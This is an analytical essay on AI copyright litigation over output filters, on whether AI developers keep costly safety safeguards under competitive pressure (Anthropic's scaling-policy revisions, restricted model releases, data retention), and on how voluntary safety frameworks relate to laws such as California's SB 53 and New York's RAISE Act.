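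Filters have been central to a lawsuit that music publishers brought against Anthropic in 2023. The publishers asked the court to stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics and to stop Anthropic from training on them. Anthropic replied that any such output was a "bug", according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

The two sides then agreed that Anthropic would maintain its "already implemented Guardrails" and apply them to future models, as reported in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). This resolved the request about answers and required little change from Anthropic, which was already using the filters. In March 2025 the judge refused to ban training on the lyrics while the case continued.

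Anthropic now uses its output filters in its defence. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in question, and that it has strengthened its guardrails. The publishers answer that the lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

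The publishers also allege that Anthropic chose a data-cleaning tool called Newspaper because it removed more copyright notices from web pages than the alternatives, which would keep Claude from printing those notices beside the lyrics. Dickstein and Perry (2025) report in *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* that the judge considered this a sufficient allegation of intent for the claim to proceed. Anthropic says the publishers haven't shown that it removed any notices. Developers routinely strip menus and footers from web pages, so the choice of tool could have an innocent explanation.

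The judge has yet to decide whether the training was fair use. At an October 2026 hearing, she seemed open to Anthropic's argument and suggested that lyrics Claude had mixed together might also be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In early November, a California judge dismissed separate claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

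A court in New York is considering the same question in a group of cases against OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, argues that training is fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the court that developers could buy licences instead, and that knowingly using pirated works should count heavily against them. If the court agrees about licences, filters will be a much weaker defence, because an author can lose a licence fee even if the filters block every copied sentence.

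### What authors, customers and developers gain

Output filters make it harder to read a novel through a chatbot without paying, but the novelist still isn't paid for the use of the book in training, and the chatbot can still write competing books. Synthetic data can reduce memorisation, although it may also let developers avoid paying for licences. Business customers benefit most reliably, because an indemnity covers them even if the developer's legal arguments fail.

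Developers benefit most from filters where courts focus on what users see. In Germany, they also have to address what the model has memorised. A developer that wanted to reduce copying, and not just its liability, would remove duplicates from its training data, turn off the filters to test its models for memorised books, and publish the results.

Much of the remaining argument is about facts that only developers know. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's top court not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. In November 2025, a judge in the New York cases ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over their communications about deleted training datasets, according to Law360.

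The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, developers describe their main sources, the most heavily used websites and any synthetic data, but they don't have to list titles. Yew and Judge add that the requirement allows for trade secrets. A novelist could learn that a developer had used a large collection of books without learning whether it included hers.

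A searchable index of the titles in the training data would show authors whether their books were used, and a record of where each copy came from would show whether the developer had bought or pirated it. For synthetic data, the developer would also have to name the teacher model and the works that model had rewritten. Judges would still have to decide whether the training was lawful. An index wouldn't show how much of a book the model had memorised, so authors would also need an independent tester with access to the unfiltered model.

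## Whether companies keep costly safeguards when rivals do without them

A filter that blocks copied lyrics costs a developer little and may help it in court. Delaying a new model for weeks, or refusing to sell it to most customers, can cost far more, and rivals may also win the customers that a cautious developer turns away.

Anthropic has the longest public record of deciding whether to keep safeguards that rivals do without. It was the first company to publish a safety framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. It has since revised the framework eight times, and the revisions show which promises it was still willing to make as competition increased.

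### From a promise to wait to a promise that depends on rivals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was based on if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, mainly covers filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and protection against theft of the model's parameters.

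Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the original pledge as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That summary makes no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic would have to wait if its filters weren't ready, even if a competitor was about to release an equally dangerous model without filters.

The table shows the main changes since then.

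| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from dangerous; lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
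| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the unconditional pledge with company plans, advice to the whole industry and three commitments tied to competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefined the point at which two of the three commitments apply |

Version 3.4 was still the latest in early December 2026.

Some early changes to Anthropic's policy made it easier to satisfy. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic explained that a way around the filters would endanger far more people than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but a company that writes its own standard can adjust it shortly before having to meet it.

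### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy worked best inside the company. To meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. It also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish similar frameworks.

The claim about classifiers is plausible, because a rule that blocks a launch gives every team a reason to finish the safeguard. But Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, to avoid the scandal of a customer using Claude to make a weapon. Anthropic also writes that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards on its own at reasonable cost, so its decision to adopt them is weak evidence of what it would do if a safeguard were very expensive.

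It expected the higher levels to be much harder, for three reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models appear before such studies end.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic saw little progress on safety in Washington.
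- **Feasibility.** The research organisation RAND described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose, so it changed its promise instead.

Anthropic also argues in the new policy that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

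A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. In this example, advanced AI development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic has a 30% chance of being first, the overall chance of going well is 66% if it takes part and 60% if it stops.

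The argument fails if Anthropic's participation makes its rivals hurry. If that lowered their chance of success from 60% to 50%, the overall chance would be 59%, slightly worse than if Anthropic had stopped. Mowshowitz makes this objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that Anthropic leads other companies to race by racing towards much more powerful AI itself.

### When the new policy requires delay

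An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
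| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

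A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this part of the definition is met only if AI progress as a whole speeds up. If progress would have slowed to 40% of its former rate without AI's help, and AI tools bring it back to 100%, the definition isn't met, even though the tools have made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well continue without accelerating. The clarification also means that AI could do much of the company's research before either of the first two commitments applied.

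No commitment requires delay when several companies are closely matched and at least one of them is careless. The first commitment applies only when a company has a clear lead, and the second applies only when no rival is careless. If Anthropic had four serious competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having a convincing safety argument, the chance that all four had one would be about 41%.

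Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic will seldom have the kind of lead that would oblige it to wait.

Conditional promises can still be useful. In the first example based on Choi and colleagues' race model, each company expected to earn 200 if both released early and 221 if both waited. If one company could convincingly promise to do whatever the other did, the other would prefer to wait. Anthropic's second commitment resembles such a promise, but a rival would find it hard to rely on because it covers only highly capable models, it also depends on every other competitor, and Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

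### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its safeguards partly conditional before Anthropic did. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The conditions were that OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

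Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on whether" organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some precautions do little for society unless every relevant developer takes them.

The three companies' policies differ in what happens when a company doesn't know how careful its rivals are. Under OpenAI's clause, the safeguards stay in place until OpenAI confirms that a rival has been careless. Under Anthropic's first two commitments, Anthropic must delay only if it has strong evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Google DeepMind's wording leaves the outcome open.

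Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If the company relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, its own rules require both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, to approve the report. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation.

### How defenders and critics read the change

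*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewritten policy by someone at Anthropic, accepts that many readers thought the company's earlier commitments were binding. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On this reading, the new version openly states a condition that had always existed.

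GovAI is also sympathetic to the change, with reservations. It thinks a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. It values the Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The defence shows that Anthropic probably didn't deceive careful readers, but it is less convincing on whether the change matters. A company that has promised to stop has to explain itself if it carries on, and employees can hold it to the promise. Once the promise depends on evidence about competitors, the company only has to say that the evidence is unclear to carry on.

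Anthropic replaced some of the old obligations with non-binding public goals and grades its own progress on them. It has met at least a few. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal method for finding ways past its weapons filters that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. The company reports that it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. Non-binding goals can evidently lead to real work, but this one doesn't require the company to hold back a product.

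Amodei argues that competition for staff also helps keep safeguards in place. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices mainly to get hired, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts people. He also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low, so he doubts that persuading rivals to match them would justify speeding up the AI race.

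### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because the model was unusually good at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Amodei later called the model perhaps the most emblematic example of AI's power and risks, and said it could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

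Restricting access to Mythos Preview cost Anthropic whatever other customers would have paid. It probably lost less than it would have against closer competitors, because customers who couldn't buy the model had few equally capable ones to switch to. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

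Law explains Anthropic's decision to limit sales less well. California's law required the company to publish a safety framework, a much lighter duty, though a company whose model helped criminals rob a bank could expect lawsuits. The restriction also had some commercial benefits, because it advertised the model's power and introduced the model to potential customers. It would have protected the public whether or not Anthropic had those benefits in mind.

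About two months later, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with a safeguard that sent some risky requests to a weaker model. It continued to limit Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. Anthropic therefore kept the strict safeguard for one model and used a cheaper one for the model it wanted to sell widely.

### Data retention for Claude Fable

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it added a second safeguard, which was to store customers' requests and the models' answers for at least 30 days. Such records help a developer detect an attack split into many harmless-looking requests. For example, an hour of questions about a bank's software, a day of questions about passwords and a week of code repairs might look suspicious only when viewed together.

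The data retention rule began as a safety goal. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report, promised in its public plans, on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. In June, it told customers they couldn't opt out of the rule. Agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing still applied, but only to older models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* advised businesses that using the new models overrode such agreements, even on other companies' cloud platforms.

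Law firms, hospitals and banks often have their own duties of confidentiality, so the rule prevented some of them from using the model. Although it was intended to improve safety, the rule also made one kind of independent testing harder. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose the questions.

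In a risk report that August, Anthropic predicted that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike the rule. Mowshowitz partly blames the rule for Anthropic's slower third quarter. A loss of only 1% of that quarter's revenue would have been about $170 million.

Government intervention makes the effect harder to isolate. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, notes that Anthropic withdrew the new models on 12 June, three days after launch, and attributed the decision to the US government. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the retention rule still in force. Some customers may have stayed away because they feared another interruption.

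Anthropic began to loosen its data retention requirement within three months of the launch. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that it did so after businesses complained and OpenAI offered to store nothing. Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it said would eventually give customers the same privacy. In late November, it let business customers keep requests and answers on their own servers, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

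Of the three product decisions, this is the clearest example of competition changing a safeguard. Customers disliked the safeguard, a rival offered an alternative, and Anthropic changed it. The result may still be good for safety if Anthropic can detect attacks without holding the records. If it can't, customers gained privacy but the public lost some protection against hackers. Anthropic could settle this by testing both systems on the same staged attacks and publishing how many each caught.

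### Moonshot and the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some performance to make an open-weight model safer. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

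The reduction in performance is modest. The model failed 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, but it kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. It would still be much more useful to an attacker than the older model.

Moonshot published the model's parameters in November, so any lasting safeguard had to be built in during training. Even then, a user with suitable data, expertise and enough effort could restore some of the missing skill through further training.

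Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. Fear of regulators could also explain the choice, since Moonshot could not recall the model if they objected later. Pressure from rivals explains it less well, because a higher score would have made the model look better beside theirs. The choice seems to have done little harm to Moonshot's reputation, because the model still led the open-weight models on an independent index in early December (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The case suggests a developer may accept a small competitive loss without an agreement, but it can't show whether Moonshot would have accepted a large one.

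### "Pacing the Frontier" and the prospectus

In 2026 many people at AI companies asked for rules that would slow all the companies down. The open letter Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). A 28 July copy of the signatures (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that some saw a risk in speaking openly.

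Anthropic had already called for a slowdown in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares days earlier. The timing would suit a company that wanted investors to see it as powerful and responsible. But the timing is weak evidence of that motive, because a company about to take on shareholders also has a reason to settle its position on safety first.

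In September, Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access employees have, that governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else.

Anthropic took a similar position in its prospectus, filed in October. According to Mowshowitz, it told investors that it would accept the evaluators but would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. In his reading, Anthropic also told them that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. An investor who believed this would want Anthropic to develop AI faster.

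According to the filing, directors must balance shareholders' interests with the public's, which is a weaker duty than putting safety first, so it matters a great deal who does the balancing. Anthropic gives its seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

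#### The six-week delay

A month after the filing, Anthropic slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had paused the general release of new advanced models as well.

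Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He presented it as voluntary rather than required by the competitor commitments. The delay therefore supports Anthropic's claim that it will sometimes do more than its policy requires. It also shows the drawback of relying on discretion, because a rival couldn't have predicted the delay from the policy and had no reason to plan a slowdown of its own.

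Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. For a company worth more than $1 trillion, that is at least $70 billion, several times its sales in six weeks. The rise is weaker evidence that safety pays than it appears, because investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, or taking the delay as a sign that the next model was very powerful.

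Another doubt, raised by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, was that Anthropic might lose little from the delay if it had just finished one round of training and was spending its computing power on the next stage. Others replied that moving so many researchers was clearly expensive, and that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could check by looking at how the computers set aside for training were used during those six weeks.

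Amodei also wants a legal limit on how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. Under his proposal, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Without a law that binds its rivals, Anthropic is willing to wait about a sixth to a quarter as long as it recommends for everyone. This difference is unusually direct evidence of how much competition reduces a company's caution, though Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment and could lengthen them.

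### Models held back from release

In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others to stop training them. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

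Withholding a model costs the company sales. It protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, but much less from the model itself. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

A company that withholds a model from sale keeps much of the benefit, because it can still use the model to write code, run experiments and build the next one, while rivals have no chance to study or copy it. Suppose selling a model would earn $2 billion, but using it privately would bring the next model forward by a month, worth $3 billion. If the company doesn't have enough computing power to do both, it earns more by withholding the model. A developer that withholds a model but uses it for research may therefore be competing harder than one that sells it.

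Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. It told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In these statements, neither company said how much it uses its withheld models for research, the information an outsider would most need.

### Which safeguards survived

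The table sorts these choices by what happened to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Outcome by December 2026 | Likely main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters against biological weapons | Kept and strengthened | Affordable; a disaster would be ruinous |
| Restricted access to Mythos-class models | Kept for Mythos 5; replaced by filters for Fable | A lead over rivals, then the value of wider sales |
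| Removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kept at release | Small loss of performance |
| Anthropic's promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards | Made conditional | Rivals' conduct; doubt that one company could comply |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safeguards | Conditional since at least 2025 | Rivals' conduct |
| Anthropic's promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dropped | Unnecessary complexity, according to Anthropic |
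| Compulsory 30-day data retention | Dropped for businesses, with a substitute | Lost customers and a rival's better offer |

The companies mostly kept safeguards that cost them little or that they adopted while they had a lead. When a safeguard could have stopped them from competing, they made it conditional on what their rivals did. This fits the race models better than the hope that customers will pay for every kind of safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is the main exception, and how much it cost the company is still unknown.

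These cases may not be typical, because companies have more reason to publicise the safeguards they keep than the ones they abandon. Anthropic appears often here partly because it publishes the history of its policy. A fair comparison would need a list from each developer of every safeguard it had promised, the date and reason for each change, and an estimate of the cost.

The cost estimates matter because simply counting safeguards could mislead. Suppose a developer promised 40 safeguards that would cost $1.25 billion a year in total. It then kept 25 of them ($50 million), made 10 conditional ($1 billion), and dropped 5 ($200 million). It could truthfully say that it had kept most of its safeguards, even though it was spending only 4% of what all 40 would have cost.

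Developers should also disclose each time they relax or skip a safeguard because of a competitor, name the competitor, and let an independent reviewer see the evidence. For a postponed model, they could report when it would otherwise have been ready and how much computing power they moved to safety work. For a withheld model, they could report how much of the developer's research the model does. Rivals would learn from these figures, so a developer might reasonably share the most sensitive ones only with evaluators it has already given access.

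## Whether voluntary safety frameworks delay binding law or prepare it

Anthropic was able to loosen its safety framework because it had written the framework itself. A law could take that freedom away, but it isn't obvious whether voluntary frameworks make such a law more or less likely.

Some critics think voluntary safety frameworks delay binding law, because legislators may decide they can wait if companies already test their models and publish their policies. Yew and Judge therefore count company evaluations among the ways companies can change regulation. Others think the frameworks prepare the way for law, because legislators can make practices compulsory after companies have tried them out.

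| | If frameworks delay law | If frameworks prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Companies point to their frameworks when a binding law looks likely, and the law stalls | Laws follow within a few years, once companies have tried the practices |
| Content | Laws that pass require little beyond what companies already do | Laws start from company practice and add duties, penalties and outside checks |
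| Lobbying | Companies oppose binding versions of their own promises | Companies support binding versions, even stricter ones |

Both explanations could be right. A framework might help to defeat a strict law and then serve as the model for a milder one.

### The argument that the science was too young

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors.

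Anthropic told the legislature that July that it would support the bill only with amendments. It objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a company over poor precautions before anyone was hurt. Anthropic argued that this might make sense in a mature industry, but that AI safety was "a nascent field". Its leaders had spent months drafting its framework and still had trouble when they first applied it to a product.

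The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Dario Amodei still wrote that the newness of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

OpenAI had also called risk evaluation "nascent" when the US government asked for comments in 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a similar case in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), which called the bill's requirements "premature".

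Yew and Judge think this argument reinforces itself. Companies describe their evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stricter safeguards, but too immature to support a law. They then fund more research, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and postpones the law again. For example, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have paid into a fund for independent safety research.

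The companies' two claims are easier to reconcile than this suggests. A test can be good enough to guide a company's own engineers but too unreliable for a court to base a fine on, since two testers might get different results. The argument's weakness is that companies could keep making it however much the tests improve. A company that sincerely believed the argument could say how reliable the tests would have to become before it would accept a law.

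Waiting also allows harm that an earlier law would have prevented. Suppose a rough law passed in 2024 would prevent $10 billion of harm a year, and a better one passed in 2027 would prevent $14 billion. The early law would prevent $30 billion before the later one began, and the later one wouldn't catch up until the middle of 2034. If legislators could instead improve the early law in 2027, waiting would gain nothing. The case for delay is therefore strongest where a bad law would be hard to amend.

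Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main stated reason was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so the argument about young science may not have been decisive. He also asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape a milder law, SB 53, which he signed a year later. The sequence fits both explanations, since California got a law but lost a year and some of the strictest provisions.

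### Exemptions for open-source models

Companies also asked legislators to exempt some models. In 2021 Google urged the EU to "make clear that open-source software is out of scope" of its AI Act, because it was "critically important to AI innovation". Meta sought exemptions too, according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and has compiled the companies' lobbying positions.

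The final Act contains an exemption, in Article 2(12), for AI systems released under free and open-source licences. Yew and Judge present this as a success for Google's request. The exemption is narrower than Google asked for, because it doesn't cover high-risk systems, banned uses or systems whose users must be told they are dealing with AI. A separate exemption spares developers of open general-purpose models some paperwork, unless their models are powerful enough to pose large-scale risks. Universities and volunteer programmers also wanted exemptions, so Google's request may have made little difference.

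Much depends on what counts as open source. Yew and Judge warn that Meta calls its Llama models open-source, and that journalists repeat the label, although many people dispute it. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, licences that limit user numbers don't count as open source, which appears to rule Llama out.

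The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions "throughout the bill" during the debate over California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed.

### Which duties were new

Three sets of rules now cover much of what the voluntary frameworks do. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The table lists each one's duties for the largest developers.

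| | Earlier company practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published by several companies from 2023 | Must publish and follow one | Must publish and follow one | Must write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Report on each new model | Common, but sometimes late or missing | Must publish at release | Must publish at release | Must give to the AI Office |
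| Reporting serious incidents to government | No regular system | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside testing | Voluntary | Must disclose any | Must disclose any | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by the AI Act: €15 million or 3% of turnover |

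The first two duties mostly codified what the leading companies already did. Incident reporting and the fines were new. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protects some employees who report dangers.

Codifying a practice can still change behaviour. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published the model's safety report, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. A company that releases a model covered by SB 53 without a published safety report now risks a fine, though a small one for a company of its size.

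These laws also share the main weakness of the voluntary system. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore, without breaking the law, replace an unconditional promise with one that depends on what its rivals do, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

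The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. This is good evidence that company practice can limit what a law requires, because California had written its law around companies' published frameworks, and that law then became the obvious compromise for New York.

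The EU Code requires more. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they consider acceptable, hold back models that exceed it, and use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They still choose their own limits, but the AI Office can question those choices.

### Who supported what

The table combines the Future of Life Institute's findings up to mid-2025 with later decisions on the RAISE Act and the EU Code.

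| | EU AI Act drafts, 2022–23 | SB 1047, 2024 | Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Critical, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Supported final version | Signed |
| OpenAI | Wanted lighter duties | Opposed | Supported | Supported final version | Signed |
| Google | Wanted lighter duties | Opposed | Supported | Trade groups opposed | Signed |
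| Meta | Wanted lighter duties | Opposed | Supported | Trade groups opposed | Refused |
| xAI | None found | Elon Musk supported | None found | — | Signed safety chapter only |

In 2023 OpenAI argued that general models such as GPT-4 should face strict duties in Europe only when someone adapted them for a particular use. That would have moved much of the burden to its customers. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, which Meta still has to obey.

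The 2025 column is the strongest evidence for the delay explanation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted federal law to override the states' rules, a step known as preemption, when Congress had passed no safety rules to replace them. Each said it wanted a single national standard, but an override without one would have left the companies with neither state rules nor a national standard to follow.

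By then, leading AI companies, including OpenAI, had moved from asking for regulation and warning of dangers to talking about growth and beating China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested that the government's AI Safety Institute could serve as the industry's main point of contact.

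Political donations are also informative, because a company can praise a law while its leaders fund its author's opponents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave the money personally, so his donation doesn't prove OpenAI's position. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

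### Safe harbours for companies that follow a framework

Legislators can also encourage companies to adopt a framework without requiring it, by offering a safe harbour (protection from some liability) to those that follow a recognised framework or pass an outside review.

Texas has enacted a limited version. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans AI systems designed for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, so the defence doesn't affect claims by injured people under other laws.

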